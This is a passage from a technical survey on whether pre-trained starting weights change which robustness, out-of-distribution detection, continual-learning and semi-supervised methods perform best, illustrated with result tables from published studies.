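A network can do well on average and still fail on a small part of the data. In Waterbirds, the usual test case, the network must tell landbirds from waterbirds. About 95% of the training images show landbirds on land or waterbirds on water, so a network can get most of them right from the background alone. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land and only 56 show waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy is the network's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background.

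Instead of the average loss over all images, group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises

max_g (average loss over the images in group *g*).

Suppose the average loss on the 56 waterbirds on land is 1.5. They make up 1.2% of the data, so they add less than 0.02 to the ordinary average. Under Group DRO, the loss is the full 1.5 unless another group does worse. But to use Group DRO, somebody has to label the group of every training image.

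JTT ("just train twice") avoids that by training one network normally, then training another with extra weight on the images the first misclassified. Last-layer retraining, or DFR, trains the network normally, freezes the backbone and fits a new final layer to data with balanced groups. DFR can work only if the backbone has learned to represent both the bird and the background.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, tested 20 methods on 12 datasets. With no group labels available, DFR had the highest average worst-group accuracy, 66.2% against 59.9% for ordinary training (ERM). Two other methods that retrain the final layer came next. Izmailov and colleagues had argued in 2022 that ordinary training already learns good enough features. Yang and colleagues found this was true for misleading cues such as the background, but not for every kind of shift. When some subgroups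 were simply rare, balancing the data for the final layer alone didn't help.

The experiments test how much the starting weights matter by running ERM, JTT and DFR from 11 image checkpoints. Six of the results below come from a ViT-B pre-trained with labels, either on ImageNet-1K, which is the usual starting point for Waterbirds, or on larger collections. SWAG consists of 3.6 billion Instagram pictures with their hashtags. The figures are worst-group accuracies with group labels available.

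| Data and pre-training images | ERM | JTT | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ImageNet-1K | 51.2 | 52.6 | 80.4 |
| Waterbirds, ImageNet-21K | 69.9 | 73.8 | 87.2 |
| Waterbirds, SWAG | 82.7 | 81.2 | 87.5 |
| CheXpert, ImageNet-1K | 40.4 | 64.5 | 70.1 |
| CheXpert, ImageNet-21K | 47.5 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| CheXpert, SWAG | 48.7 | 67.3 | 72.5 |

On Waterbirds, replacing the ImageNet-1K weights with SWAG weights improves ERM by 31.5 points, slightly more than the 29.2 points that DFR adds to the ImageNet-1K network. DFR's gain shrinks from 29.2 to 17.3 to 4.8 points as the pre-training data grow, so a researcher who used only SWAG weights might conclude that DFR helps little. On the chest X-rays of CheXpert, however, the same change of weights improves ERM by only 8.3 points, and DFR still adds 23.8 points to the SWAG network. One plausible reason is that SWAG was pre-trained on Instagram images,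 which include many more birds than X-rays.

Yang and colleagues wrote that the pre-training dataset appeared to have the biggest impact "by far", but they were comparing it only with the type of network and the type of pre-training. The dataset doesn't necessarily matter more than the robustness method, and on CheXpert it clearly matters less.

DFR ranks first on Waterbirds with all 11 checkpoints, and first or tied for first on CheXpert with all 11. JTT's effect on Waterbirds changes from a 3.9-point gain with ImageNet-21K weights to a 1.5-point loss with SWAG weights, but the difference is small. On NICO++, a collection of objects in varied settings, DFR lowers worst-group accuracy with eight of the 11 checkpoints. Those results are hard to interpret because scores such as 0%, 33.3% and 50% suggest that the worst group has only a handful of test images.

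The reversal is clearer in text classification. CivilComments is a set of online comments to classify as toxic or not. BERT and SciBERT have the same design, but BERT was pre-trained on books and Wikipedia, and SciBERT on scientific papers. Without group labels, JTT raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 65.6% to 69.6% but lowered SciBERT's from 61.1% to 58.3%. DFR lowered BERT's by 3.2 points and raised SciBERT's by 1.4.

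The numbers are too unsteady for this to be a clean example. In the main part of the same benchmark, also without group labels, JTT averaged 51.0% on CivilComments over three runs, well below ERM's 63.2%. The swap also disappears when group labels are available, because DFR then leads on all five language models tested.

### A method whose advantage survived

Group DRO needs a group label for every image, while JTT trains without them. *BARACK* (Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) needs group labels for only a few images. It trains a network on those images to predict the missing labels, then runs Group DRO with the predictions.

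Like most work in this area, their main experiments started from a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet with labels. They worried that the results might depend on this choice, partly because of possible leakage from ImageNet, so they repeated three experiments with weights from RotNet, a self-supervised method that learns by predicting how far an image has been rotated. The table gives worst-group accuracy for ERM and then for BARACK, which had 32 group-labeled images from each group for training and another 32 for validation.

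| Dataset | Label-based weights | RotNet weights | RotNet weights, augmented data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.6 → 89.6 | 38.4 → 73.3 | 56.0 → 83.0 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 39.7 → 83.8 | 39.3 → 84.4 | 39.3 → 84.6 |
| U-CIFAR10 (animal or vehicle) | 88.4 → 94.5 | 79.3 → 88.9 | 82.3 → 89.7 |

BARACK's gain is large in every cell for Waterbirds and CelebA, and on CelebA it is always 44 or 45 points. On U-CIFAR10, the RotNet weights leave more room for improvement, and the gain rises from 6.1 points to between 7.4 and 9.6.

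Group DRO with all the group labels stayed ahead of BARACK in every comparison except CelebA with RotNet weights and no augmentation, where the 1.8-point difference was about as large as the variation between runs. The table of RotNet results leaves out JTT and the other methods that BARACK beat when training started from label-based weights. The table is therefore good evidence that BARACK still provides a gain when the checkpoint changes, but only weak evidence about how competing methods rank.

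### Fine-tuning without losing robustness

A good checkpoint may already cope with sketches, odd viewpoints or blurred pictures, and fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can destroy that ability. Several methods try to prevent this. WiSE-FT averages the weights of the network before and after fine-tuning:

W = α W_before + (1 − α) W_after,

where α is normally 0.5. A model soup averages more than two networks. LP-FT, which Kumar and colleagues proposed, runs linear probing before full fine-tuning, as TURN does.

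In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) introduced ImageNet-RIB, a benchmark for such methods. It uses eight variants of ImageNet, including drawings, cartoons and deliberately difficult photographs. They fine-tuned a checkpoint on one variant and measured how its accuracy on the other seven changed. They repeated this for each variant and averaged the changes, so a score of −5 means fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the variants not used for fine-tuning by five points on average.

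The scores below are all for ViT-B/16 networks. Each checkpoint is named for the data it was first pre-trained on, but all four had also been trained on ImageNet-1K before the test. The OpenAI and LAION-2B checkpoints began as CLIP models. The soup averages the original network with three fine-tuned versions.

| Method | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-21K | OpenAI | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.3 | −5.5 | −38.0 | −38.1 |
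| LP-FT | 2.3 | −2.6 | −36.9 | −37.1 |
| WiSE-FT | 3.6 | 1.7 | −18.1 | −21.6 |
| Model soup | 3.9 | 2.2 | −16.0 | −17.9 |
| Linear probing | 0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

Of the nine methods tested, the soup is the best on both ImageNet checkpoints, and linear probing is the best on the other two. Plain fine-tuning lowered the LAION-2B network's average on the eight variants from 61.5% to 23.4%, but raised the ImageNet-1K network's average from 42.7% to 44.0%.

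Each score compares a network with an earlier version of itself, so a method's gain is its score minus the score for plain fine-tuning. For linear probing, the gain is −0.6 points when starting from the ImageNet-1K weights and 36.1 points when starting from the LAION-2B weights. The gain is larger with the larger pre-training dataset because the score for plain fine-tuning drops sharply. Repeated runs differed by only a few tenths of a point, so chance does not explain the increase.

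Linear probing protects robustness partly by learning less from the new data. Starting from the ImageNet-1K weights, plain fine-tuning fitted 98.4% of the training images in ImageNet-R, a variant made up of paintings, toys and other renditions, while linear probing fitted 60.4%. Linear probing may therefore not suit a team that needs high accuracy on its new data.

Linear probing's lead over weight averaging also depends on how the weights are averaged. When Hwang and colleagues tried other values of α, the best for both CLIP-based checkpoints was 0.9, which keeps the network close to its original weights. WiSE-FT then scored −1.6 from the OpenAI weights and −2.4 from the LAION-2B weights, against −2.0 for linear probing on each. They chose 0.9 using the test results, which favours WiSE-FT, but the default α clearly caused much of the original gap of 16 to 20 points.

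The optimiser, the rule that turns the loss into weight changes, matters just as much. The main experiments used stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001, a standard choice for ImageNet classifiers. With AdamW and a learning rate of 0.00001, which are common for CLIP models, plain fine-tuning from the LAION-2B weights lost 4.8 points instead of 38.1. If linear probing still scored −2.0, it would beat plain fine-tuning by only 2.8 points. Hwang and colleagues repeated only plain fine-tuning with AdamW, so their results don't show which method would do best with that optimiser. As with Forward Correction in 2019, some of the reversal may come from the training settings.

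Their tests of CLIP models without the extra ImageNet training include two checkpoints of the same network, ViT-B/32, one trained on 100 million LAION images and the other on 400 million. Starting from the 100-million-image checkpoint, the soup did best, scoring 2.3 against −1.5 for EWC, a method that penalises changes to the weights most important for earlier training. Starting from the 400-million-image checkpoint, EWC did best, scoring −5.4 against −15.0 for the soup. These runs also used the original optimiser, so a gentler one might bring the two methods' scores closer together.

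## Do the starting weights change which method best detects unfamiliar inputs?

The starting weights sometimes change which method best detects unfamiliar inputs. The evidence for this is more direct than for distribution shift, because several studies ran the same detectors on the same type of network with and without pre-training. Hendrycks and colleagues used only one detector in 2019, which was based on the classifier's output. Later studies compared it with detectors that use the classifier's internal features. Which kind does better depends on the starting weights, the network and the unfamiliar images, and in some cases on how the researchers measured success.

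These comparisons also avoid a problem that affected Forward Correction. Most detectors only calculate a score from a trained network, so two of them can be compared on the same weights. A difference in learning rate then can't explain why one beats the other.

### Two ways to score an input

The detector from the 2019 study is maximum softmax probability (MSP). If *p*_k(*x*) is the probability that the classifier gives to class *k* for image *x*, the score is

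S_MSP(*x*) = max_k *p*_k(*x*).

Mahalanobis distance measures how far the image's features lie from those of the training images. Let *h* be the image's features, μ_k the average features of the training images in class *k*, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary within classes. The score is

S_Maha(*x*) = −min_k (*h* − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ_k).

This finds the nearest class average. Deviations count more in directions where images of the same class normally differ little. Because of the minus sign, a low score suggests an unfamiliar image, as with MSP.

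An invented example shows how the features determine which score works. Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier has only two features. The average cat is at (2, 0) and the average dog at (−2, 0), and within each class both features follow independent bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the probability of "cat" is 1 / (1 + e^(−4*h*₁)), where *h*₁ is the first feature. The team sets each detector's cut-off so that 95% of cats and dogs pass, then tests two networks on a photograph of a truck. The networks produce identical features for cats and dogs but different ones for the truck.

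| Score | Cut-off | First network, truck at (2, 6) | Second network, truck at (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | Flag below 85% | 99.97%, accepted | 50%, flagged |
| Squared distance | Flag above 5.6 | 36, flagged | 4, accepted |

In the first network, the truck looks like a cat on the only feature the classifier uses, but its second feature is far outside the normal range. In the second network, the truck lies halfway between the two classes, so the classifier assigns them about equal probability, but plenty of real cats are just as far from the average cat. The two networks are equally accurate on cats and dogs, so accuracy can't be used to choose between the detectors.

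A detector's false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unfamiliar images it accepts at this 95% cut-off, so lower is better. Some of the studies below report FPR, and others report AUROC, where higher is better.

### ResNet-50 with random and pre-trained weights

In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) took networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10 images as the unfamiliar inputs, a ViT reached an AUROC of 95.5% with Mahalanobis distance and 91.9% with MSP, compared with about 85% for the best earlier result. Mahalanobis distance beat MSP on every network they tried, but its lead ranged from 0.6 points on a ResNet to 7.5 on a ViT with self-supervised pre-training. They didn't train the same networks from scratch, so we can't tell from these results whether pre-training changed the lead.

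Techapanurak and Okatani (2021) did make that comparison in *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification*. Starting from either random weights or an ImageNet checkpoint, they trained a ResNet-50 on one of five image collections and treated the other four as unfamiliar. Their version of Mahalanobis distance adds up distances from several layers. The table averages their AUROC results over the four unfamiliar collections, with three training runs for each result.

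| Known images | From scratch, MSP | From scratch, Mahalanobis | Pre-trained, MSP | Pre-trained, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 83.5 | 79.4 | 83.2 | 95.0 |
| Plant seedlings | 77.1 | 99.8 | 96.2 | 100.0 |
| Dogs | 71.8 | 72.7 | 99.7 | 98.5 |
| Birds | 49.8 | 78.4 | 98.1 | 99.3 |
| Cars | 62.4 | 77.7 | 95.4 | 99.7 |

In the food row, MSP leads Mahalanobis distance by about 4 points when the network is trained from scratch and trails it by about 12 after pre-training. Much of the gap after pre-training comes from the plant images, which MSP detects badly. Without them, MSP still leads from scratch, by 17 points, and still trails after pre-training, but by only 1.

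The food result is also one of the fairest comparisons in the table, because the network trained from scratch was a reasonable classifier, with 75.5% accuracy against 80.5% after pre-training. On dogs, birds and cars, the networks trained from scratch were right less than 27% of the time. The better method also changes for dogs, in the opposite direction, but the two methods are only about a point apart with either set of starting weights. For birds, Mahalanobis distance's lead over MSP falls from 29 points to 1 after pre-training, mostly because MSP is already close to 100%.

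When the unfamiliar images were closely related to the known ones, MSP performed best both with and without pre-training. Techapanurak and Okatani trained on 46 kinds of food and used 47 other kinds as the unfamiliar images. MSP scored 82.5% from scratch and 84.6% after pre-training, compared with 51.3% and 61.9% for Mahalanobis distance. Techapanurak and Okatani had first removed eight foods that also appear in ImageNet. *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (2023) studies what happens when such overlap remains.

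A third detector scores an image by the angle between its features and each class's direction. It did slightly better than MSP in both food tests and was at or near the top in most of the other experiments, with or without pre-training. It requires a different final layer, so a team can't simply add it to a finished classifier.

### Medical images and a choice of checkpoints

The ranking of detectors can change more than once as the starting weights vary. In *Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?*, Oh, Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava (2024) trained a ResNet-50 on some types of colorectal tissue and tested whether nine detectors could flag the types left out of training. They started from random weights, an ImageNet checkpoint and three checkpoints from self-supervised pre-training on 19 million pathology images. The table includes a third detector, k-nearest neighbours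 (KNN), which measures the distance from an image's features to those of similar training images. All figures are AUROC.

| Starting weights | MSP | Mahalanobis | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.6 | 59.1 | 69.0 |
| ImageNet | 84.7 | 76.5 | 87.3 |
| Pathology, MoCo v2 | 78.4 | 82.6 | 79.9 |
| Pathology, SwAV | 80.9 | 87.5 | 87.0 |
| Pathology, Barlow Twins | 81.8 | 87.8 | 92.1 |

Mahalanobis distance beats MSP by 2.5 points when training starts from random weights, trails it by 8.3 with ImageNet weights and beats it by 4 to 7 with the pathology weights. These are averages over three choices of left-out tissue, with ten runs each, so one lucky run is unlikely to explain them. A researcher who compared only random and ImageNet weights might conclude that pre-training makes Mahalanobis distance a poor choice, but that would be wrong for the pathology weights.

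The best detector changes less across starting weights than the order of these two does. KNN ranks first of the nine detectors when training starts from random, ImageNet or Barlow Twins weights. ViM, which combines features and class scores, ranks first with the other two sets of starting weights. Oh and colleagues called the ranking of detectors "volatile" but still recommended ViM as a first choice for this task.

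Their breast-tissue results for the same network are harder to use. The version with ImageNet weights classified only 43.8% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 73.3% for the version trained from scratch, which suggests that training from the ImageNet weights went wrong.

### NINCO and the effect of ImageNet-21k

Larger comparisons need test images that are unfamiliar. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the test sets commonly used with ImageNet classifiers and found many that showed ImageNet objects. In two popular sets, Places and Species, more than half did. Some images came from classes that overlap with ImageNet's, such as "hayfield" with "hay", while others had an ImageNet object in the background. A good detector should accept these images, but the test counts accepting them as a mistake.

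The contamination also hid part of the difference between detectors. After the researchers removed the contaminating images from Species, a ViT's FPR fell by 33.2 points with Mahalanobis distance and by 25.6 with MSP. They then built NINCO, a new test set of 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image themselves.

They tested 11 detectors on public ImageNet classifiers. Some had trained from random weights on the standard ImageNet alone, while others had first trained on ImageNet-21k. These are the average FPRs over the NINCO classes:

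| Network | From scratch, MSP | From scratch, Mahalanobis | Pre-trained, MSP | Pre-trained, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 69.5 | 60.0 | 51.9 | 27.5 |
| DeiT3-B | 67.3 | 64.0 | 61.8 | 53.9 |
| BiT (a large ResNet) | 78.8 | 83.5 | 67.8 | 50.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 64.7 | 65.8 | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Swinv2-B | 69.9 | 63.9 | 51.1 | 62.8 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 65.3 | 62.5 | 50.7 | 62.9 |

Mahalanobis distance and MSP switch order on three of the six networks. On BiT, Mahalanobis distance moves from 4.7 points behind MSP to 17.8 points ahead. On Swinv2-B and EfficientNetV2-M, it moves from slightly ahead to about 12 points behind.

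Only the BiT reversal also appears in the AUROC results. By AUROC, Mahalanobis distance beats MSP on Swinv2-B and EfficientNetV2-M with or without pre-training, although its lead shrinks from about 5 points to less than 2. FPR measures performance at a single cut-off and AUROC measures it across all cut-offs, so the FPR reversal matters more to a team that needs to accept 95% of ordinary images than to one that can choose its cut-off freely.

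ReAct, a detector that caps unusually large feature values before computing a score, changes rank even more. On ConvNeXt-B, it ranks second to last of the 11 detectors when the network is trained from scratch (85.9% FPR) and first when it is pre-trained (40.5%). A modified Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the image's distance to the average of all training images, is steadier. It beats MSP on all six networks trained from scratch and on four of them after pre-training.

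Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that pre-training on ImageNet-21k helps feature-based detectors in particular. Their results support this when each network uses its best detector, which is always feature-based. The lowest FPR is between 54% and 64% for the networks trained only on the standard ImageNet, and between 28% and 53% for those pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. However, pre-training barely changed the FPR of one feature-based detector, Mahalanobis distance, on Swinv2-B and EfficientNetV2-M.

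The kind of pre-training also matters. A ViT-B that started from CLIP weights was slightly more accurate on ImageNet than one pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, but its FPR with Mahalanobis distance was 53% or 56%, depending on the CLIP checkpoint, compared with 27.5% for the ImageNet-21k model. For EfficientNet-B7, self-training on a very large image collection raised accuracy from 84.9% to 86.8%, but it also raised the FPR of Mahalanobis distance from 68.1% to 87.4%, while MSP's fell slightly.

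The comparison is less controlled than the ResNet-50 experiments because it used public checkpoints, with only one "from scratch" and one "pre-trained" version of each network, and the two versions may also differ in other training settings. Several of the measured differences are large, however.

Detectors that do well on average on photographs can still fail on very simple images. Bitterwolf and colleagues tried the detectors on synthetic images, such as the completely black image a broken camera might produce. With Mahalanobis distance, ConvNeXt-B accepted every black, white and grey image as familiar, with or without pre-training, while the pre-trained ViT-B rejected them all.

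### Can the features predict when Mahalanobis distance will work?

In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) looked for properties of the features, measured on ordinary images alone, that would predict how well Mahalanobis distance detects unfamiliar ones. They compared about 20 public checkpoints, mostly Vision Transformers and their relatives, on five sets of unfamiliar images, including NINCO.

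Two properties stood out. The first, *m*, is roughly the number of directions in which features vary in the neighbourhood of a typical image. The second describes how variation within a class is spread over directions. If λ_i is the variance in the *i*-th widest direction, they fitted the line

log λ_i ≈ *a* + *s* *i*.

A steep slope *s* means images of the same class differ mainly in a few directions. Checkpoints with a lower value of *m*|*s*| tended to have a lower FPR. Janiak and colleagues had examined many other properties of the same checkpoints, so the relationship may be weaker on new ones.

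Their results include two networks with and without ImageNet-21k pre-training. Pre-training increased Mahalanobis distance's average lead over MSP across the five test sets from 10.8 to 18.0 points on ViT-B and from 11.7 to 19.1 on DeiT3-B. This agrees with the NINCO results for the same two families of network, but the two studies aren't fully independent because both took checkpoints from the same public library.

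Rescaling every image's features to the same length before measuring Mahalanobis distance, a common adjustment, had less consistent effects. On ViT-B, it lowered the FPR by 0.3 points when the model was trained from scratch but raised it by 3.0 points after pre-training on ImageNet-21k. On DeiT3-B, it helped in both cases.

Janiak and colleagues therefore made the amount of rescaling adjustable by replacing the features *z* with *z* / ‖*z*‖^β, where ‖*z*‖ is their length. Setting β to 0 changes nothing, and setting it to 1 makes all lengths equal. They chose β for each checkpoint based on how *m*|*s*| changed. The average FPR was 40.4% with no rescaling, 37.6% with equal lengths and 37.2% with the chosen β, so most of the improvement came from making the lengths equal. The rule for choosing β is a little puzzling because a low *m*|*s*| goes with good detection when comparing checkpoints,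 but within one checkpoint the rule usually picks the β that makes *m*|*s*| highest.

### Calibration

None of these studies measured whether a calibration method reduces calibration error more when training starts from random weights or from pre-trained ones. Techapanurak and Okatani did test whether temperature tuning, the calibration method from the 2019 study, improves MSP's detection of unfamiliar images. On the car classifier, it raised the average AUROC from 62.4% to 67.6% when training started from scratch, but lowered it from 95.4% to 90.1% after pre-training. On the food classifier, it improved detection slightly in both cases. Calibration and detection are different goals, so the drop on cars doesn't mean that temperature tuning made the pre-trained classifier's confidence less accurate.

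## Does the same problem appear in other machine-learning comparisons?

Much the same problem appears in continual learning, where pre-training changed which of two leading methods came first, and in long-sequence modelling, where pre-training removed most of the gap between two kinds of network. It may also appear in semi-supervised learning, where methods that use unlabelled images often did no better than fine-tuning a pre-trained network on the labelled images alone. None of these comparisons concerns robustness, but they differ in what they hold fixed, which helps in judging how much we can conclude from the robustness studies.

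### Learning classes one group at a time

In continual learning, a network learns tasks in sequence. A network trained on cats and trucks tends to forget them when it later trains on frogs and ships, because the new training changes weights that the old classes depended on. Lee, Zhong and Wang (2022), in *Do Pre-trained Models Benefit Equally in Continual Learning?*, compared 11 methods meant to prevent this. One of their tests, Split CIFAR-100, divides the 100 classes into 20 groups of five. The network goes through each group's images only once, ten at a time, and can keep up to 1,000 images in memory. After the last group, it has to sort test images into all 100 classes.

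Experience replay (ER) mixes stored images into the later training. iCaRL also stores images and penalises the network if its outputs for the old classes drift. SCR adds a loss that pulls features of same-class images together and pushes features of different classes apart. The table gives accuracy, averaged over three runs, when training starts from random weights and from a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet.

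| Data and starting weights | ER | iCaRL | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-100, random | 9.07 | 14.26 | 25.80 |
| Split CIFAR-100, pre-trained | 43.69 | 56.64 | 51.93 |
| Split Mini-ImageNet, random | 8.56 | 11.61 | 33.87 |
| Split Mini-ImageNet, pre-trained | 56.91 | 72.40 | 67.94 |
| Split CUB200 (birds), random | 1.24 | 1.82 | 5.64 |
| Split CUB200 (birds), pre-trained | 21.05 | 39.95 | 43.03 |

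On Split CIFAR-100, iCaRL scores 11.5 points below SCR when training starts from random weights, but 4.7 points above it after pre-training. The order changes because SCR's gain over the ER baseline falls from 16.7 points to 8.2, while iCaRL's rises from 5.2 to 13.0.

iCaRL also overtakes SCR on Split Mini-ImageNet, but those images come from ImageNet, so the pre-training data overlapped with the task. Lee and colleagues included this test on purpose, to see what happens when the two are nearly the same. On Split CUB200, SCR stays ahead. No method got more than 6% of the birds right from random weights, though, so the ranking from scratch doesn't mean much there.

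The two setups differed in more than their starting weights. For training from scratch, the researchers used a narrower ResNet-18 with a smaller first filter and a learning rate ten times as high. They also left the CIFAR images at 32 by 32 pixels, but enlarged them to 224 by 224 for the pre-trained network. Split CUB200 is the only one of the three datasets with the same image size in both setups, and the only one on which SCR kept its lead. That may be a coincidence, since the bird images differ from the others in many ways, but it's still unclear how much of the CIFAR-100 reversal comes from the weights.

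Some of their other runs on Split CIFAR-100 better isolate the effect of the weights. These runs all used a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, with the same image size and learning rate, and differed in whether the pre-training used labels. With label-based weights, iCaRL scored 59.2% and beat SCR, whose score the paper gives as 46.2% in one table and 56.2% in another. With self-supervised weights, SCR reached 50.6%, while iCaRL scored between 24.3% and 40.8% across three checkpoints. The better method can therefore depend on the weights alone, at least when both sets are pre-trained.

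Lee and colleagues also gave six of the methods a second stage of training, with 30 passes through the stored images after the last group. With this stage added, SCR scored highest of the six when training started from random weights (23.1%) and lowest when it started from the label-based ResNet-50 (51.6%). ER scored 14.7% from random weights and 65.4% from the ResNet-50, which was the highest score of all. A researcher who trained only from scratch would therefore have had little reason to consider ER further.

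### Pre-training on the task's own data

In *Never Train from Scratch*, Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) used a cleaner design, comparing a Transformer with S4, a network built for long inputs, on the six classification tasks in the Long Range Arena. The inputs are roughly 1,000 to 16,000 items long. One task is to classify film reviews read character by character, and another is to recognise CIFAR-10 photographs fed in as a single row of grey pixels.

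A Transformer compares the items in a sequence with one another directly. S4 reads them in order and carries a hidden state *x* from step to step:

*x*_n = A *x*_(n−1) + B *u*_n, *y*_n = C *x*_n,

where *u*_n is the input at step *n* and *y*_n is the output. An input from *k* steps ago affects the present output through C Aᵏ B. If A were a single number, a value of 0.9 would cut that influence to about 0.003% after 100 steps, while 0.999 would keep 90% of it. S4's inventors therefore chose starting values that make the influence fade slowly. This means that even an S4 trained "from scratch" begins with weights designed for long sequences, and an ordinary Transformer doesn't.

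Amos and colleagues pre-trained both networks on the task's own training data, a method they called self pre-training. They hid part of each input (half of an image, 15% of a text) and trained each network to fill in the missing part, without labels. Then they fine-tuned it on the same examples with the labels. *Pre-train to Gain* did something similar with noisy images.

| Task | Transformer, from scratch | S4, from scratch | Transformer, pre-trained | S4, pre-trained |
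|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps (nested lists) | 47.90 | 59.60 | 61.49 | 61.25 |
| Text | 79.08 | 86.82 | 91.02 | 90.34 |
| Retrieval (pairs of documents) | 82.31 | 90.90 | 91.57 | 88.74 |
| Image | 75.04 | 88.65 | 86.04 | 89.36 |
| Pathfinder (tracing lines) | 76.64 | 94.20 | 94.16 | 94.92 |
| PathX (longer Pathfinder) | 84.72 | 96.35 | 92.98 | 96.94 |
| Reported average | 74.28 | 86.09 | 86.21 | 86.75 |

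S4's average lead over the Transformer falls from 11.8 points to 0.5 after self pre-training. (S4's six pre-trained scores average 86.9, which would make the gap 0.7.) When both models are trained from scratch, S4 leads on every task. After self pre-training, the Transformer leads on three, but two of those leads are under a point, and the third, on Retrieval, is due in large part to a drop in S4's score. The results are therefore much stronger evidence of a smaller gap than of a change in order.

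In this design, both versions of a network learn from exactly the same examples, so extra data can't explain a difference between them. The same is true of the adversarial-training experiments of Singh and colleagues. The remaining explanations are the fill-in-the-gap objective and the extra training time.

Amos and colleagues checked the training time in two ways. They trained the networks from scratch until they stopped improving. They also ran a test on two tasks with a fixed total number of epochs, 150 for Image and 30 for Text, and spent part of that total on pre-training:

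| Task and network | No pre-training | 20% of epochs | 40% of epochs | 60% of epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, Transformer | 75.0 | 84.5 | 85.0 | 84.3 |
| Image, S4 | 87.8 | 87.2 | 87.7 | 87.6 |
| Text, Transformer | 79.1 | 90.2 | 90.6 | 90.7 |
| Text, S4 | 87.5 | 89.5 | 89.1 | 88.9 |

When the total number of epochs is fixed, spending a fifth of them on pre-training cuts S4's lead over the Transformer on Image from 12.8 points to 2.7. On Text, it turns S4's 8.4-point lead into a small lead for the Transformer. Extra training therefore doesn't explain the change on these two tasks. The fixed-epoch test didn't cover the other four.

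The paper also contains a complete comparison, which much of the robustness literature lacks. The researchers trained S4 with its designed starting values and with ordinary random ones, in each case with and without self pre-training. Over four of the tasks, the designed values add 8.5 points when the model is trained from scratch but only 1.9 after self pre-training. For DLR, a simpler relative of S4, the gain falls from 22.3 points to 2.9. In the terms used for robustness methods, the interaction is −6.6 points for S4 and −19.4 for DLR.

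The gap between the Transformer and S4 doesn't always close. On recordings of spoken words, S4's lead fell from 9.2 points to 5.0 when the networks could use the whole recording, but stayed at about 9 when they could use only what came earlier. On the Image task, with networks of only about 100,000 weights, it fell from 12.9 points to 9.0. S4 also handles inputs that are too long for the Transformer to process with a reasonable amount of computation. On a version of PathX with 65,536 items, self pre-training raised S4 from 67.8% to 87.1%, and the researchers couldn't run the Transformer.

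### Learning from unlabelled images

Suppose the team with the cat-and-truck classifier has only a few labelled photographs but thousands of unlabelled ones. Semi-supervised methods train on both. One such method, FixMatch, has the network classify a slightly altered copy of an unlabelled photograph. If the network's confidence is high enough, FixMatch uses that prediction as the label for training on a heavily altered copy. FlexMatch sets a different confidence threshold for each class, and SoftMatch gives less weight to less confident predictions instead of discarding them. The natural baseline is a network fine-tuned on the labelled photographs alone.

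Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, tested these methods on CLIP and DINOv2 checkpoints. They chose six datasets that are hard for a linear classifier on fixed pre-trained features, and used two amounts of labelled data for each, which makes 12 settings:

| Dataset | Classes | Labelled images per class |
|---|---|---|
| DTD (textures) | 47 | 3 or 6 |
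| SUN397 (scenes) | 397 | 3 or 6 |
| Resisc45 (land seen from above) | 45 | 1 or 2 |
| Retinopathy (eye images) | 5 | 40 or 80 |
| Clevr-Count (counting objects) | 8 | 10 or 20 |
| KITTI (distances in driving scenes) | 4 | 5 or 10 |

A large labelled validation set would defeat the purpose of semi-supervised learning, so Zhang and colleagues chose the settings without labels. They computed seven scores on held-out unlabelled images, such as how well the predicted classes match natural clusters in the features. They ranked every configuration on each score and picked the one with the best average rank. They used this rule for every method, but the range of configurations they searched differed. With LoRA, for instance, the labelled-only baseline had 24 configurations and trained for 50 epochs, while each semi-supervised method had three configurations and trained for 30 epochs.

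The table gives the average accuracy over the 12 settings. AdaptFormer, like LoRA, keeps most of the pre-trained network fixed and trains small added parts. FineSSL is a semi-supervised method designed for pre-trained networks.

| Checkpoint and tuning | Labelled only | FixMatch | FlexMatch | SoftMatch | FineSSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, full fine-tuning | 47.4 | 43.7 | 45.3 | 46.3 | 19.5 |
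| CLIP, LoRA | 55.7 | 53.7 | 56.2 | 59.7 | 53.9 |
| CLIP, AdaptFormer | 55.5 | 53.7 | 53.9 | 56.3 | 51.6 |
| DINOv2, full fine-tuning | 43.5 | 38.3 | 37.5 | 40.1 | 23.9 |
| DINOv2, LoRA | 56.0 | 47.6 | 48.6 | 50.2 | 49.8 |
| DINOv2, AdaptFormer | 51.6 | 47.7 | 47.8 | 48.5 | 46.8 |

Labelled-only training has the highest average in four of the six rows, so thousands of extra images often didn't help. SoftMatch has the highest average in the other two, both with CLIP. With LoRA, SoftMatch gains 4.0 points when starting from the CLIP weights but loses 5.9 when starting from the DINOv2 weights, which looks like another reversal between checkpoints.

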